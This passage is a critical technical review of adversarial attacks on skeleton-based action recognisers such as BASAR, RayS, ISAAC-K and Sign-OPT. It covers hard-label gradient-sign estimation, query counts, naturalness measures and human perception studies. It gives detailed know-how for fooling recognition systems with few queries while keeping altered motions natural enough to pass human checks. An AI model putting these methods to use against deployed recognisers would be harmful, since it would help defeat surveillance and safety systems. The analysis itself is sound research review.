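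RayS weakens the case further. With projection, it fooled SGN on 96.0% of HDM05 motions with an average position deviation of 0.89, about a thirteenth of BASAR's, so fooling SGN does not require changes as large as BASAR's results suggest. Diao and colleagues themselves observed that BASAR's search against SGN converges early and then has difficulty improving the motion, so some of SGN's apparent robustness is probably due to a weakness in that search.

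Newer recognisers were not consistently harder to attack. On HDM05, attacking CTR-GCN required a position deviation of 0.67, close to MS-G3D's, and attacking FR-HEAD required 0.15, close to ST-GCN's.

### What viewers noticed

Diao and colleagues recruited 50 people aged 20 to 54 to judge motions altered by BASAR. Of these, 86% were under 30 and 88% were men. About a quarter had research experience in action recognition or adversarial attacks. Age, gender and background had no obvious effect on the answers. The study covered only untargeted attacks on HDM05, whose recordings are clean enough for viewers to notice alterations.

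The participants answered three kinds of question:

- **Deceitfulness:** Each viewer watched 45 altered motions, 15 for each of the three recognisers, for six seconds each. The viewer then chose between the true label and the recogniser's wrong label.
- **Naturalness:** Each viewer saw 60 pairs of altered motions, one made with projection and one without, and picked the more natural of the two or answered "can't tell".
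- **Indistinguishability:** Each viewer saw 40 pairs with the original on the left, and knew that it was the original. The motion on the right was either altered or the original again, and the viewer said whether the two looked the same. Half of the pairs came from attacks on ST-GCN and half from attacks on MS-G3D.

On the first question, viewers chose the true label 79.64% of the time: 88.13% for ST-GCN, 83.33% for MS-G3D and 67.47% for SGN. Guessing would give 50%, so the SGN result is weak, with viewers choosing the recogniser's wrong label nearly a third of the time. Some of these errors may have nothing to do with the attack, because the two labels can be very similar. One attack on SGN changed the predicted label from "punch right front" to "punch right side". The test included no unaltered motions to show how often people confuse such labels anyway.

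Viewers found the projected motion more natural in 85% of comparisons. Diao and colleagues describe this as a preference for on-manifold motions, but a third of the pairs came from attacks on MS-G3D, where projection almost never put a motion on the manifold. The result therefore supports projection, which also smooths the movement, more than it supports the rules on bones and joints.

In the side-by-side test, viewers judged 89.90% of altered motions identical to the originals, with 94.63% for on-manifold motions and 84.69% for off-manifold ones. With projection, almost all ST-GCN results are on-manifold and almost all MS-G3D results are off-manifold, so the ten-point difference could partly come from the recognisers. The test did not include SGN, whose altered motions were the most visibly different.

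The participant screening probably made the result more favourable. Diao and colleagues discarded anyone who recognised fewer than 80% of the identical pairs as identical. This removes people who answer at random or see differences everywhere, but keeps anyone who answers "same" every time without looking, since they get every identical pair right. Including a few pairs with an obvious difference would have caught such answers.

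Diao and colleagues also wrote that BASAR outperforms the white-box attack of Wang and colleagues, which scored 80.83% on HDM05 in a similar 2021 test with 41 people. But that attack's score varied widely with the recogniser, from 90.00% for ST-GCN to 80.83% for 2s-AGCN and 42.22% for HRNN, an older recurrent network. BASAR's 89.90% covers ST-GCN and MS-G3D, so the choice of recognisers could explain all of its advantage. Wang and colleagues also replayed the motions at a third of normal speed, which makes differences easier to spot. Their attack scored slightly higher than BASAR on the question about labels, with 86.77% on HDM05.

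### When a natural motion is still the wrong one

An on-manifold motion need not resemble the original, so a physically possible kick would qualify as an altered version of drinking. Diao and colleagues expected that some of BASAR's on-manifold results against SGN would look normal when shown alone but would fail a side-by-side comparison with the original.

A guard who checks a suspicious label sees only the altered motion, so the side-by-side test is stricter than an attacker needs. But if the motion shows a different action, the guard will still notice, and the attack has failed by the definition of an adversarial motion, however natural the movement looks.

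A recogniser that mislabels a natural motion has made an ordinary error, and ST-GCN makes such errors on 12.8% of HDM05 test motions without any attack. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* made the same connection for images in 2018, concluding that robustness to on-manifold examples is essentially the ability to generalise to new data. The error is an attack if the attacker can produce it on demand from a motion whose original action people still recognise.

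An altered motion can keep the action recognisable by staying close to the original, but larger changes can work too. In 2021 Wang and colleagues compared altered motions made by minimising different quantities. Viewers preferred the version that controlled both acceleration and bone length, even though it generally moved the joints further than the version that minimised distance alone. Controlling acceleration alone came second, distance alone third, and distance plus bone length last. Constant bone lengths therefore did little for viewers when the movement was jerky, so the on-manifold share may be an unreliable measure of naturalness.

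In 2025 Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that altered motions stay close to the originals in ISAAC-N, a companion to ISAAC-K. It replaces body parts that are irrelevant to the action. For example, it can give a person who is drinking a different leg posture, which is an obvious change but doesn't alter the action.

### A test based on smoothness

Chang and colleagues argued in June 2026 that earlier attacks leave noise in the motion, and that people will notice it as motion capture improves. They also objected to measures that compare an altered motion with its original. A motion can be close to a natural one and still be unnatural, because natural motions are sparsely distributed among all possible sequences of coordinates. They proposed to score the altered motion by itself:

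naturalness = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (d⁴J/dt⁴) dt,

where J(t) is a joint's position, T is the length of the motion and a lower score is better. Their reasoning is that muscles activate smoothly, so natural movement should have small high-order derivatives. As printed, the integral depends only on the third derivative at the start and the end, and everything in between cancels out. The measure makes sense only with the size of the fourth derivative inside the integral.

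The fourth derivative is much more sensitive to jitter than acceleration is. Suppose a hand waves once a second, 30 centimetres to either side. Its acceleration peaks at about 12 metres per second squared, and its fourth derivative at about 470 metres per second to the fourth. If the hand jumps one centimetre out of place for a single frame at 30 frames a second, the jump adds 18 to the acceleration, one and a half times the wave's peak, and 48,600 to the fourth derivative, about a hundred times the peak. The fourth derivative will detect noise that acceleration might miss, but not a knee that bends backward smoothly or an arm that is too long throughout the motion.

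Chang and colleagues tested their diffusion-based attack on 100STYLE, HDM05 and NTU 60. On the two motion-capture datasets they attacked four recognisers, including SkateFormer and FR-HEAD. All of them used randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the input. The comparison methods were the 2021 attack of Wang and colleagues and three gradient-based attacks designed for images, among them I-FGSM, which takes repeated small steps along the gradient signs. Each method could use 2,000 iterations. The average naturalness scores were:

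| Dataset | Chang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100STYLE | 16.39 | 111.31 | 169.3 |
| HDM05 | 184.47 | 991.50 | 1,284.58 |
| NTU 60 | 395.78 | 403.91 | 398.99 |

On clean motion capture, the diffusion-based attack produces much smoother motions. Chang and colleagues' tables include no score for unaltered recordings, so it is unclear how close a score of 16.39 is to that of real movement. On NTU 60, the advantage in smoothness is only 2%, and I-FGSM did better on another measure, the distance between the distributions of accelerations in altered and natural motions (3.73 against 10.50). Chang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the recordings, which hides the noise from the attacks.

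The defence put the gradient-based methods at a disadvantage, because random noise makes gradients unreliable. Chang and colleagues checked this by averaging the gradients over many noisy versions of the motion. Against one of the recognisers on 100STYLE, this raised the success rate of Wang and colleagues' attack from 42.65% to 81.00% but worsened its naturalness score from 97.73 to 341.36. The diffusion-based attack scored 16.05 in that setting. It also scored better than TASAR, a transfer attack from 2024, when no method could use the attacked recogniser's gradients (17.34 against 52.50).

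Chang and colleagues did not test BASAR. They mention it only to say that it measures plausibility relative to the original motion, whereas their measure uses the altered motion alone. Their criticism could well apply to BASAR's random exploration, which adds noise to the positions of all joints outside the spine. But projection removes part of that noise, as the fall in angular acceleration deviation shows, and they did not measure how much remains.

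They also ran a study with volunteers, but did not report how many took part. Each volunteer received a batch of original and altered motions with the same label and picked out those that seemed to have been attacked. The volunteers selected the diffusion-based results least often. Nobody asked them which action or style the motions showed, although the attack steers each motion towards another class. The study therefore supports the claim that the altered motions look natural, but does not show whether viewers would still give them their original labels.

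## How can gradient signs be estimated from labels alone?

When one of BASAR's random sideways steps restores the correct label, the attacker uses that result only to adjust the size of later steps. The result also gives information about direction, because if moving one way restores the correct label, moving the opposite way probably keeps the wrong one. Attacks that estimate gradients combine the results of many steps, both failed and successful, to work out which way to move. The main methods were developed for still images in 2019.

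### The distance to the decision boundary

Let d be a direction in which to change the original motion x, with one number for each coordinate of each joint in each frame. The boundary distance in that direction is

g(d) = the smallest r > 0 for which c(x + r d/‖d‖) ≠ c(x).

In a targeted attack, the condition is c(x + r d/‖d‖) = t. Only the direction of d matters, because d is divided by its length ‖d‖. The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest g(d), which gives the same solution as minimising the distance L(x, x′) subject to a wrong label. This helps because g usually changes smoothly as d turns, whereas the label stays constant and then jumps.

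The attacker can measure g(d) by binary search, which repeatedly tests midpoints. In the two-dimensional example used for BASAR, the original is at (0, 0) and the label is wrong wherever u + v is at least 2, so g is 2 in the direction (1, 0). Suppose the attacker knows only that the label is wrong at distance 3. Queries at the midpoints show that the label is correct at 1.5, wrong at 2.25, correct at 1.875 and wrong at 2.0625. After these four queries, the attacker knows that the boundary lies between 1.875 and 2.0625.

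Binary search works only if the label changes once within the range. If the label is wrong between distances 2 and 2.5, correct again up to 5 and wrong beyond that, a binary search between 0 and 6 finds the boundary at 5 and misses the nearer one at 2. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) therefore notes that binary search is reliable only in a small region, and that elsewhere the attacker has to scan the line in small steps first.

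### Two kinds of gradient sign

To reduce g, the attacker needs to know how g changes when d turns slightly. The Opt attack, an earlier image method, picks a random direction u, measures g(d + εu) for a small ε, and compares it with g(d). This takes many queries because the two distances are nearly equal. In the example, with d = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) and ε = 0.01, the boundary distance falls from 2 to 1.9803. Measuring that difference to within about 1% takes 14 queries if the search starts from the range 0 to 3, and the result applies to only one random direction. According to Cheng and colleagues, hard-label attacks of the time typically needed more than 20,000 queries per image.

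An attacker can save most of these queries by checking only whether g rises or falls. "Gradient sign" can then mean the sign of the change along a chosen direction u, which is a single +1 or −1, or the sign of every coordinate of the gradient, which for a full skeleton sequence is a list of 22,500 values of +1 or −1. The two coincide only when u changes a single coordinate, such as the height of the left wrist in frame 12.

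Coordinate signs are useful when the attacker limits the largest change to any single coordinate, as Cao and colleagues did in 2025. If the limit is 0.4 and the gradient is roughly constant over that range, the best change moves every coordinate by the full 0.4, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry, regardless of the entry's size. If the attacker limits Euclidean distance instead, the sizes matter too, because the best change moves the coordinates that affect the label most by larger amounts.

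### Why one query is enough

Sign-OPT finds the sign along u with one query. The attacker has already measured g(d), so they go the same distance from the original in the new direction and submit the motion

x + g(d) (d + εu)/‖d + εu‖.

If the label is wrong, there is a mislabelled motion at distance g(d) in the new direction. Since g(d + εu) is the smallest such distance, it cannot be larger than g(d), and the attacker records −1. If the label is correct, the boundary normally lies further out, and the attacker records +1. This inference could fail if the new line entered a wrong-label region and left it again before reaching distance g(d), but this does not happen with a smooth boundary and a small enough ε.

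In the example, take d = (1, 0), g(d) = 2 and ε = 0.1. For u = (0, 1), the attacker submits (1.99, 0.20). The coordinates sum to 2.19, so the label is wrong and the sign is −1. For u = (0, −1), the attacker submits (1.99, −0.20), gets the correct label and records +1. In both cases, multiplying u by its sign gives (0, −1), the direction in which g increases, so a random direction that increases g is as informative as one that decreases it.

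With Q random directions, the attacker averages the results:

ĝ = (1/Q) Σ sign(g(d + εu_q) − g(d)) u_q.

The attacker then replaces d with d − ηĝ, choosing the step size η by trying several values, and measures the new boundary distance by binary search. Each round uses Q queries to estimate the signs, plus the queries for these searches.

Averaging keeps the sizes of the numbers in each u, whereas ZO-SignSGD, an older score-based method, reduces every coordinate of each term to +1 or −1 before adding. Cheng and colleagues report that using only the signs converges more slowly in practice. If the gradient is spread over many coordinates and the u are Gaussian, discarding the sizes weakens the useful part of the sum by about 20% but leaves the noise unchanged, so the attacker needs about 57% more queries for the same accuracy.

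Cheng and colleagues also tried a more elaborate estimate, SVM-OPT, which finds the shortest vector z that agrees with all the recorded signs, meaning z·u_q is at least 1 where the sign is +1 and at most −1 where it is −1. (The printed condition, z·u_q ≥ y_q with y_q as the sign, enforces only the first part.) SVM-OPT performed about as well as the average, as would be expected when Q is much smaller than the number of coordinates, because random directions are then nearly orthogonal and the two estimates nearly coincide.

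### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the same kind of answer but start from a point on the boundary instead of a direction. If x_t is that point, their estimate is

(1/B) Σ φ(x_t + δu_b) u_b,

where B is the number of trial points, each u_b is a random direction of length 1, δ is a small distance, and φ is +1 for a wrong label and −1 for a correct one. The average points into the wrong-label region, roughly at right angles to the boundary.

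In each round, the attacker estimates this direction and moves along it, shortening the move by a constant factor until the label is wrong. The attacker then runs a binary search on the line back to the original to find the next boundary point. In the two-dimensional example, the direction at (2, 0) is diagonal. A move of length 1.41 leads to (3, 1), and the search back towards (0, 0) ends at (1.5, 0.5), which is 1.58 from the original instead of 2. Sign-OPT would reach the same point by turning its direction from (1, 0) to (3, 1).

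Chen and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and suitable step sizes, these moves converge to a point where the line to the original is perpendicular to the boundary. A curved boundary may have several such points, and the one the attacker reaches need not be the closest to the original.

The trial distance δ has to be small because the boundary curves. Chen and colleagues' bound on the resulting error depends on δ multiplied by the number of coordinates, so they make δ inversely proportional to that number. A small δ requires an accurate binary search. If δ is 1/22,500 of the distance to the original, a random step typically moves the motion towards or away from the boundary by only about 1/3,400,000 of that distance. An attacker who has located the boundary less precisely than this will get the same label for nearly every step and learn almost nothing. Reaching that precision takes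 about 22 queries.

For larger attacks that cap the change to each coordinate, HopSkipJump takes the sign of each coordinate of the averaged gradient estimate. It therefore uses both kinds of gradient sign, first getting a sign for each random direction from one label, then computing the coordinate signs from all of them without further queries.

In 2019, Sign-OPT needed five to ten times fewer queries than the leading earlier methods on the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and ImageNet. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes HopSkipJump as achieving smaller median changes and higher success rates than the Boundary Attack and the Opt attack. Cheng and colleagues found HopSkipJump slightly faster than Sign-OPT at the start, but Sign-OPT slightly better in the end. The later attack RayS does not estimate gradients, and neither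 does ISAAC-K, which adapts RayS to skeletons.

### How accurate the estimate is

The accuracy of the average depends on the number of random directions Q and the number of coordinates D. A short calculation gives the relationship if the coordinates of every u are independent standard normal draws and the boundary is flat near the tested points, so that every recorded sign is correct.

Split each u into the part that lies along the true gradient and the part at right angles to it. After multiplication by the sign, the part along the gradient is always positive, and its average size is √(2/π), or about 0.80. Over Q directions these parts add up to about Q√(2/π). The sign carries no information about the other D − 1 dimensions, where positive and negative values are equally likely. Their sum is a random vector of length about √(Q(D − 1)). By Pythagoras' theorem, the cosine of the angle between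 the estimate and the true gradient is about

√(2Q/π) / √(2Q/π + D − 1).

A cosine of 1 means a perfect estimate, and 0 means the estimate is at right angles to the gradient and useless. The table applies the formula to a full skeleton sequence and to two simpler kinds of change. The first uses 75 numbers to give each of the 25 joints its own three-dimensional shift, which stays the same in all 300 frames. The second uses 750 numbers to set the changes at ten frames, and the attacker interpolates smoothly between them.

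| Numbers the attacker varies (D) | Cosine, Q = 100 | Cosine, Q = 1,000 | Cosine, Q = 10,000 | Queries for a cosine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 39 |
| 750 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 392 |
| 22,500 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.47 | about 11,800 |

At D = 22,500 and Q = 100, the estimate is about 87 degrees away from the true gradient. The formula applies almost unchanged to HopSkipJump, whose random directions differ only in having a fixed length.

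Coordinate signs taken from such an estimate are barely better than guesses when D is large. If the true gradient is spread evenly over all coordinates, 100 random directions give the right sign for about 52% of coordinates at D = 22,500 and about 82% at D = 75. Testing the coordinates one at a time would get every sign right under the same assumptions, but would take 22,500 queries per gradient for a full sequence.

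A cosine of 0.05 still lets the attacker make progress, especially early on. Suppose the boundary is flat everywhere, its shortest distance from the original is h, and α is the angle between d and the shortest route to it, so that g(d) = h/cos α. If ρ is the cosine of the estimate and the attacker chooses the best step size, one round multiplies sin²α by 1 − ρ². For D = 22,500 and Q = 100, the numbers of sign queries needed are then:

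- From 10h to 5h: about 1,100
- From 5h to 2.5h: about 4,700
- From 2.5h to 1.25h: about 30,000

The number of queries an attack needs therefore depends heavily on how close the altered motion must be to the original. Real decision boundaries curve, which can make the search easier or harder, but the same pattern appeared in the Boundary Attack, which used most of its queries on the last refinements.

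A smaller Q does not reduce these totals much, because ten rounds of 10 directions turn d about as much as one round of 100. Every round also needs a search for the step size and the boundary. If that search takes 30 queries, going from 10h to 5h takes about 1,400 queries in total with Q = 100 and more than 4,000 with Q = 10.

Cheng and colleagues proved a more pessimistic result for Sign-OPT. After T rounds, their bound on the average size of the remaining gradient is proportional to √D/√T + D/√Q. Going from 75 to 22,500 coordinates multiplies D by 300, so Q would have to grow 90,000-fold to keep the second term constant, whereas the flat-boundary calculation needs only a 300-fold increase to keep the same cosine. The bound also holds in unfavourable cases, so it does not predict how many queries a typical attack needs.

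### Choosing better directions

D is the number of values the attacker can vary independently, which can be much smaller than the size of the recogniser's input. If a system repeats a 75-frame recording to fill 300 frames, the attacker controls only 5,625 numbers, and the cosine for 100 queries doubles from 0.053 to 0.11. If the attacker instead keeps the 24 bones at their original lengths, 51 of the 75 numbers in each frame remain free, and the cosine rises only to 0.064.

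Restricting the directions further can help a lot, but only if the remaining ones affect the label. The cosine of 0.68 at D = 75 is measured against only the part of the gradient that those 75 numbers can reproduce. If this part has 20% of the full gradient's length, the cosine with the full gradient is 0.14, still well above the 0.05 from an unrestricted search. The restriction helps only if the part has more than about 8% of the full length. With 75 directions picked at random, it would have only about 6%, so the attacker would do slightly worse than with no restriction.

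Image attacks get useful restrictions from low-frequency noise, which varies slowly across the image, and from the gradients of a surrogate model. The Biased Boundary Attack, as Chen and colleagues describe it, combines the two. This cuts the number of queries considerably, but the gradients help only if the surrogate resembles the attacked model.

For skeletons, the counterpart of low-frequency noise is a displacement that changes slowly from frame to frame, which should also make the altered motion look better. With 100 unrestricted directions at D = 22,500, about 99.7% of the squared length of the estimate is noise, independent in every frame, and some of it appears in the altered motion as visible jitter. Smooth directions avoid most of this jitter, but they cannot produce an attack that depends on quick changes, and the closest misclassified motion they can reach may be further from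 the original.

### Two attacks on skeleton recognisers

Two overlapping groups of researchers applied this line of work to skeletons in 2023. *FGDA-GS* (Kang, Xia and colleagues, 2023), published in *Computers & Security*, proposed a "fast guided decision attack based on gradient signs". The phrase fits both meanings of gradient sign, which differ in how many queries they require. An attacker can estimate a rough gradient from any number of random directions, while testing each coordinate separately takes as many queries as there are coordinates.

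*QESAR* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), presented at a pattern-recognition conference, describes a second hard-label attack. Our information about its performance comes from a competing group, Cao and colleagues, who reviewed it in 2025. They classify it as an attack that changes all joints, like BASAR, and keeps the changes small. Kang and colleagues claim that it needs fewer queries than BASAR because it uses biased sampling, which makes some random directions more likely than others.

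The accuracy of QESAR's gradient estimate depends on the number of samples, which Cao and colleagues raise as an objection. The formula above shows that the same is true of Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump. A more telling test would compare the accuracy of estimates from QESAR's biased sampling and from unbiased sampling with the same number of queries.

Their objection that QESAR's constraints are not clearly specified is more serious, because constraints affect the gradient estimate as well as the appearance of the final motion. If the attacker restores all bone lengths before each query, a trial step that only stretches the forearm is undone. The recogniser then receives the unchanged motion, and its label gives no information about that step. If the attacker restores bone lengths only in the final motion, every sign is valid for the motion before restoration, but restoring the lengths may bring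 back the correct label. Anyone reproducing the attack needs to know which of these it does.

QESAR's code is not public either, and Cao and colleagues gave both reasons for leaving it out of their experiments. They still write that it needs on the order of 1,000 queries per successful attack, compared with on the order of 10 for ISAAC-K. These figures are probably not comparable. In the same 2025 experiments, BASAR's successful attacks on three-dimensional NTU 60 motions took an average of 49 to 172 queries, depending on the recogniser. If QESAR improves on BASAR and still needs about 1,000, the figure must come from a different setting, perhaps one with a stricter limit on distance. FGDA-GS does not appear in their table of earlier attacks, so their comparison does not show how QESAR or FGDA-GS would perform under the limits used for ISAAC-K.

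Cao and colleagues also argue against estimating gradients in hard-label attacks generally, saying that every update requires several binary searches. Such searches were the main use of queries in the Opt attack, which ran one for every random direction. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump search only after combining the answers from all directions. With 100 directions and 30 search queries per round, the searches use less than a quarter of the queries. Most of the remaining queries are needed because of the number of coordinates, which an attacker can reduce by moving fewer joints or by moving many coordinates together.

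## Can an attack search over signs without estimating a gradient?

An attacker who caps the largest change to any single coordinate mainly needs the sign of each coordinate's change. Gradient estimates are then only a means of finding those signs. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) instead tries signs directly and keeps the ones that bring the decision boundary closer. ISAAC-K applies the same search to skeletons.

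### How RayS tests a sign

The inputs that differ from the original by at most r in every coordinate form a cube around it. At a corner of the cube, every coordinate has changed by exactly r, either up or down. Earlier experiments on images had found that PGD, a white-box attack that follows the gradient in small steps, mostly ends at such corners. Chen and Gu therefore search only in the directions of the corners:

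minimise g(d) over all d ∈ {−1, +1}ᴰ,

where g(d) is again the boundary distance and D is the number of coordinates. A full skeleton sequence has 2²²⁵⁰⁰ such directions, a number with 6,774 digits, so nobody can compare them all. In its simplest form, RayS starts with +1 for every coordinate, flips one sign at a time and keeps a flip only if it shortens the boundary distance.

Measuring the distance after every flip would require a binary search. RayS avoids most of these searches by first making a single query in the new direction, at the shortest distance found so far. This is nearly the same query that Sign-OPT uses. The attacker rejects the flip if the label is correct and runs a binary search only if it is wrong. RayS acts on each answer immediately, whereas Sign-OPT averages many answers before changing direction.

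As an example, take an original with four coordinates, all zero, and a recogniser that gives the wrong label wherever

4u₁ + 2u₂ − 3u₃ + u₄ ≥ 6.

The attacker doesn't know this rule. With four plus signs, a binary search finds the boundary at a change of 1.5 per coordinate, since 1.5 × (4 + 2 − 3 + 1) = 6. The attacker then tries the flips in order:

| Sign flipped | Signs tried | Change per coordinate | Left side of the rule | Label | Result |
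|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | − + + + | 1.5 | −6 | Correct | Reject |
| u₂ | + − + + | 1.5 | 0 | Correct | Reject |
| u₃ | + + − + | 1.5 | 15 | Wrong | Search finds the boundary at 0.6 |
| u₄ | + + − − | 0.6 | 4.8 | Correct | Reject |

Each of the four flips takes one query, and the search after the third takes another 11 to locate the boundary to within 0.001, for a total of 15. Searching after every flip would take more than 40.

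The final signs match those of the coefficients 4, 2, −3 and 1, so RayS has found the signs of the gradient without estimating its size. On a flat boundary, one pass through the coordinates always finds the best corner, because whether a flip helps does not depend on the other signs. On a curved boundary it may depend on them. Chen and Gu prove only that, with enough queries, RayS reaches a point where no single flip shortens the distance, though flipping two signs together might still shorten it.

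### Flipping blocks of signs

One pass through the 22,500 coordinates of a skeleton sequence takes at least 22,500 queries, plus a binary search for every flip that passes the check. In Chen and Gu's published code, each search starts from a range of √D, or 150 for the full sequence, and ends once it has located the boundary to within 0.001 in Euclidean distance. This takes up to 18 queries. If half of the signs needed flipping, one pass would take roughly 200,000 queries.

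The practical version of RayS flips signs in blocks. It first flips all the signs together, then each half, then each quarter, and so on until each block contains one coordinate. This works well on images because neighbouring pixels often affect the label in the same direction.

In 2020 Chen and Gu compared this version with attacks that estimate gradients, using 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset and up to 10,000 queries per image. The table gives success rates, with the average queries per successful attack in brackets:

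| Image classifier | Largest change allowed | RayS | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 100.0% (107) | 91.2% (162) | 62.8% (3,784) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 99.8% (793) | 99.7% (1,022) | 60.1% (2,601) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 99.8% (574) | 19.9% (750) | 36.0% (3,104) |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | 0.05 | 98.9% (748) | 23.7% (652) | 39.9% (2,625) |

The test favours RayS, and Chen and Gu acknowledge this for Sign-OPT, which was designed for Euclidean distance. HopSkipJump's lower average on Inception V3 is not evidence of an advantage, because it covers only the quarter of the images that were easiest to attack.

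RayS also showed that some defences were weaker than they looked. One specially trained CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 75.3% of images correctly after 100 steps of PGD, but only 46.9% after RayS. PGD follows a loss function, a formula for how wrong the scores are, and Chen and Gu argue that this can favour images with little chance of crossing the boundary. RayS compares points on the boundary by their distance alone. Against ordinary adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images, PGD was slightly stronger, leaving 50.6% correct compared with 54.0% for RayS.

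### Choosing the joints

Diao and colleagues argued in 2022 that RayS cannot control how visible its changes to a skeleton are because it has no description of natural motion. They added BASAR's projection to address this. Cao and colleagues instead built ISAAC-K around a smaller search and two simpler corrections.

ISAAC-K first uses a surrogate model, ST-GCN, to choose the joints that matter most for the label. It does this with Grad-CAM, a technique for showing which parts of an input a network relies on. Let Fₖᵢ be the value of the network's k-th feature at joint i, y its score for the original action and N the number of joints. The importance Sᵢ of a joint is

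αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∂y/∂Fₖᵢ
Sᵢ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Fₖᵢ).

The weight αₖ is large if a small increase in feature k raises the score for the action. A joint is important if its values for such features are high.

The ranking can vary from frame to frame, so ISAAC-K counts how often each joint ranks near the top and selects the most frequent ones. It selects 18 of 25 joints for three-dimensional data and 12 of 17 for two-dimensional data. In a trial with 100 NTU 60 motions, the selections for different frames had an average cosine similarity of 0.97. With sets of 18 joints, two frames would typically share 17 or all 18, while two random sets would share about 13, for a similarity of 0.72.

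The attacker then runs the RayS search with a mask M, which sets the signs of all other joints to zero. This reduces the search from 22,500 coordinates to 16,200 in a 300-frame sequence. The boundary distance becomes

g(d) = the smallest r > 0 for which c(Θ(x + r d/‖d‖)) ≠ c(x),

with M ⊙ d, the masked signs, in place of d. The operation Θ applies the corrections for bone length and smoothness before the recogniser receives the motion.

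### Clipping bones and smoothing directions

For the bone correction, let joint i hang from a parent joint p, as a wrist hangs from an elbow. Write b = xᵢ − xₚ for the original bone and b′ = x′ᵢ − x′ₚ for the altered one. ISAAC-K's 10% limit on bone-length errors then becomes

x′ᵢ ← x′ₚ + (b′/‖b′‖) · clip(‖b′‖, 0.9‖b‖, 1.1‖b‖).

Here, clip moves any length outside the two limits to the nearer one. This correction can move joints that Grad-CAM did not select, because moving an elbow far enough also moves the wrist. It also takes the motion off the corner of the cube, because some coordinates no longer change by the full amount. The original reason for searching only the corners therefore holds less exactly for skeletons than for images.

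The smoothness correction deals with a side effect of block flipping. RayS treats its input as one long list of numbers and cuts it into equal blocks. In an image, a cut between a block of plus signs and a block of minus signs makes a faint edge. A skeleton sequence lists all joints of frame 1, then all joints of frame 2, and so on, so the same cut makes a jump between frames. If the attack changes each coordinate by one centimetre and flips the signs for frames 151 to 300, every selected joint jumps two centimetres along each axis between frames 150 and 151. At 30 frames a second, this adds 18 metres per second squared to the joint's acceleration along each axis, as much as the one-frame twitch described earlier.

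Smaller blocks are worse. With 512 blocks, each covers 44 numbers, or just under 15 joints, so a block can contain the last joints of one frame and the first joints of the next. Flipping that block moves a hand one way for a single frame while the rest of the body moves as before.

ISAAC-K counters this by smoothing the directions of change between neighbouring frames. Cao and colleagues measure the consistency of these directions as

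C = (1/(T − 1)) Σ cos(δₜ, δₜ₊₁), with δₜ = x′ₜ − xₜ,

where T is the number of frames and the sum runs over neighbouring pairs. C is 1 if every frame changes in the same direction and −1 if the direction reverses every time. One version of the paper selects the altered motion with the smallest C, but the aim is continuous change, which calls for the largest.

Because C is an average, it can stay high despite a single bad jump. In the example with frames 151 to 300, 298 of the 299 neighbouring pairs agree perfectly and one pair is opposite, so C is 0.993 even though the whole figure jerks. An attacker could avoid many such jumps by reordering the list so that all frames of one coordinate come before those of the next. With 64 blocks, flipping one block can cause 150 jumps in the usual order, two for each of the 75 coordinates, but at most two in the new order.

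### What the choice of joints contributes

Cao and colleagues tested the choice of joints by picking them at random instead of with Grad-CAM. The attack still worked, but it reached a high success rate in fewer queries with Grad-CAM's joints. One would expect a small gap, since 18 random joints include about 13 of the 18 that Grad-CAM picks. Selecting very few joints lowered the success rate, and selecting many raised the number of queries, but Cao and colleagues considered the differences minor enough to let the user decide how many joints to select.

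ISAAC-K also outperformed a version that moves all 25 joints. The paper presents this as evidence that Grad-CAM finds the decisive joints, but the order in which RayS tries directions could explain part of it. RayS starts with the same sign everywhere. If all joints move, this shifts the whole body along a diagonal and leaves the pose unchanged. During the first 31 trials, the blocks RayS flips are still about 19 frames or longer, so nearly every frame shows the original pose in a slightly different place. If only 18 joints move, the first direction already changes the pose, because those joints shift relative to the other seven.

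These early directions matter because ISAAC-K seldom gets much further. Its first binary search would take 17 queries with the tolerance in Chen and Gu's code, and successful attacks on three-dimensional NTU 60 motions averaged 20 to 75 queries, depending on the recogniser. Many attacks probably ended after a few directions. If so, they mostly shifted a group of joints together for long stretches, which would also keep the altered motions fairly smooth.

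RayS lacks a good starting direction for targeted attacks. ISAAC-K picks a random motion xₜ from the target class and starts with the signs of xₜ − x. This raised success rates above those of the adapted BASAR in nine of ten comparisons, but only to between 19% and 31%. One likely reason for the low rates is that the signs don't encode how far each joint has to move. An attacker who changes every coordinate by the same amount will usually miss the target motion and may never reach any motion that the classifier assigns to the target class.

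### The study with 80 people

Cao and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and gave them three:

- **Consistency:** Viewers chose the label that best described each of 70 motions, 10 unaltered and 60 altered.
- **Naturalness:** Viewers rated 30 unaltered and 30 altered motions from 1 to 5.
- **Realness:** Viewers saw an unaltered motion and an altered one together and picked the real one.

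Cao and colleagues report 92.5% consistency and conclude that the altered motions still show the original action. In one version of the paper, 92.5% of viewers "could not" choose the original label, which would mean the opposite, so the "not" is probably a slip. The reported consistency is higher than the 79.64% for BASAR in 2021, but the two studies used different motions and recognisers.

The naturalness ratings of altered and unaltered motions did not differ significantly (p = 0.08). If the two looked equally natural, a difference at least this large would occur in about 8% of such studies. The result is too weak to establish a difference, but it is not evidence that the motions look equally natural.

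The reported figure for realness is 32.19%, and Cao and colleagues conclude that the attack confuses viewers. But viewers who saw no difference would have split their choices about evenly. A split of roughly one third to two thirds suggests that they did see a difference, regardless of which motion most of them thought was real.

The screening was lighter than in the BASAR study. Participants needed an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier tasks, and Cao and colleagues discarded answers that took less than eight seconds, the minimum length of the motions. The choice of recognisers probably mattered more, because it left the roughest motions out of the consistency test. The altered motions in that test came from attacks on six graph networks, and none came from attacks on transformers. On three-dimensional NTU 60 data, the acceleration deviation was 0.88 for ST-GCN but 6.25 for SkateFormer,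 compared with 3.39 for BASAR on the same model.

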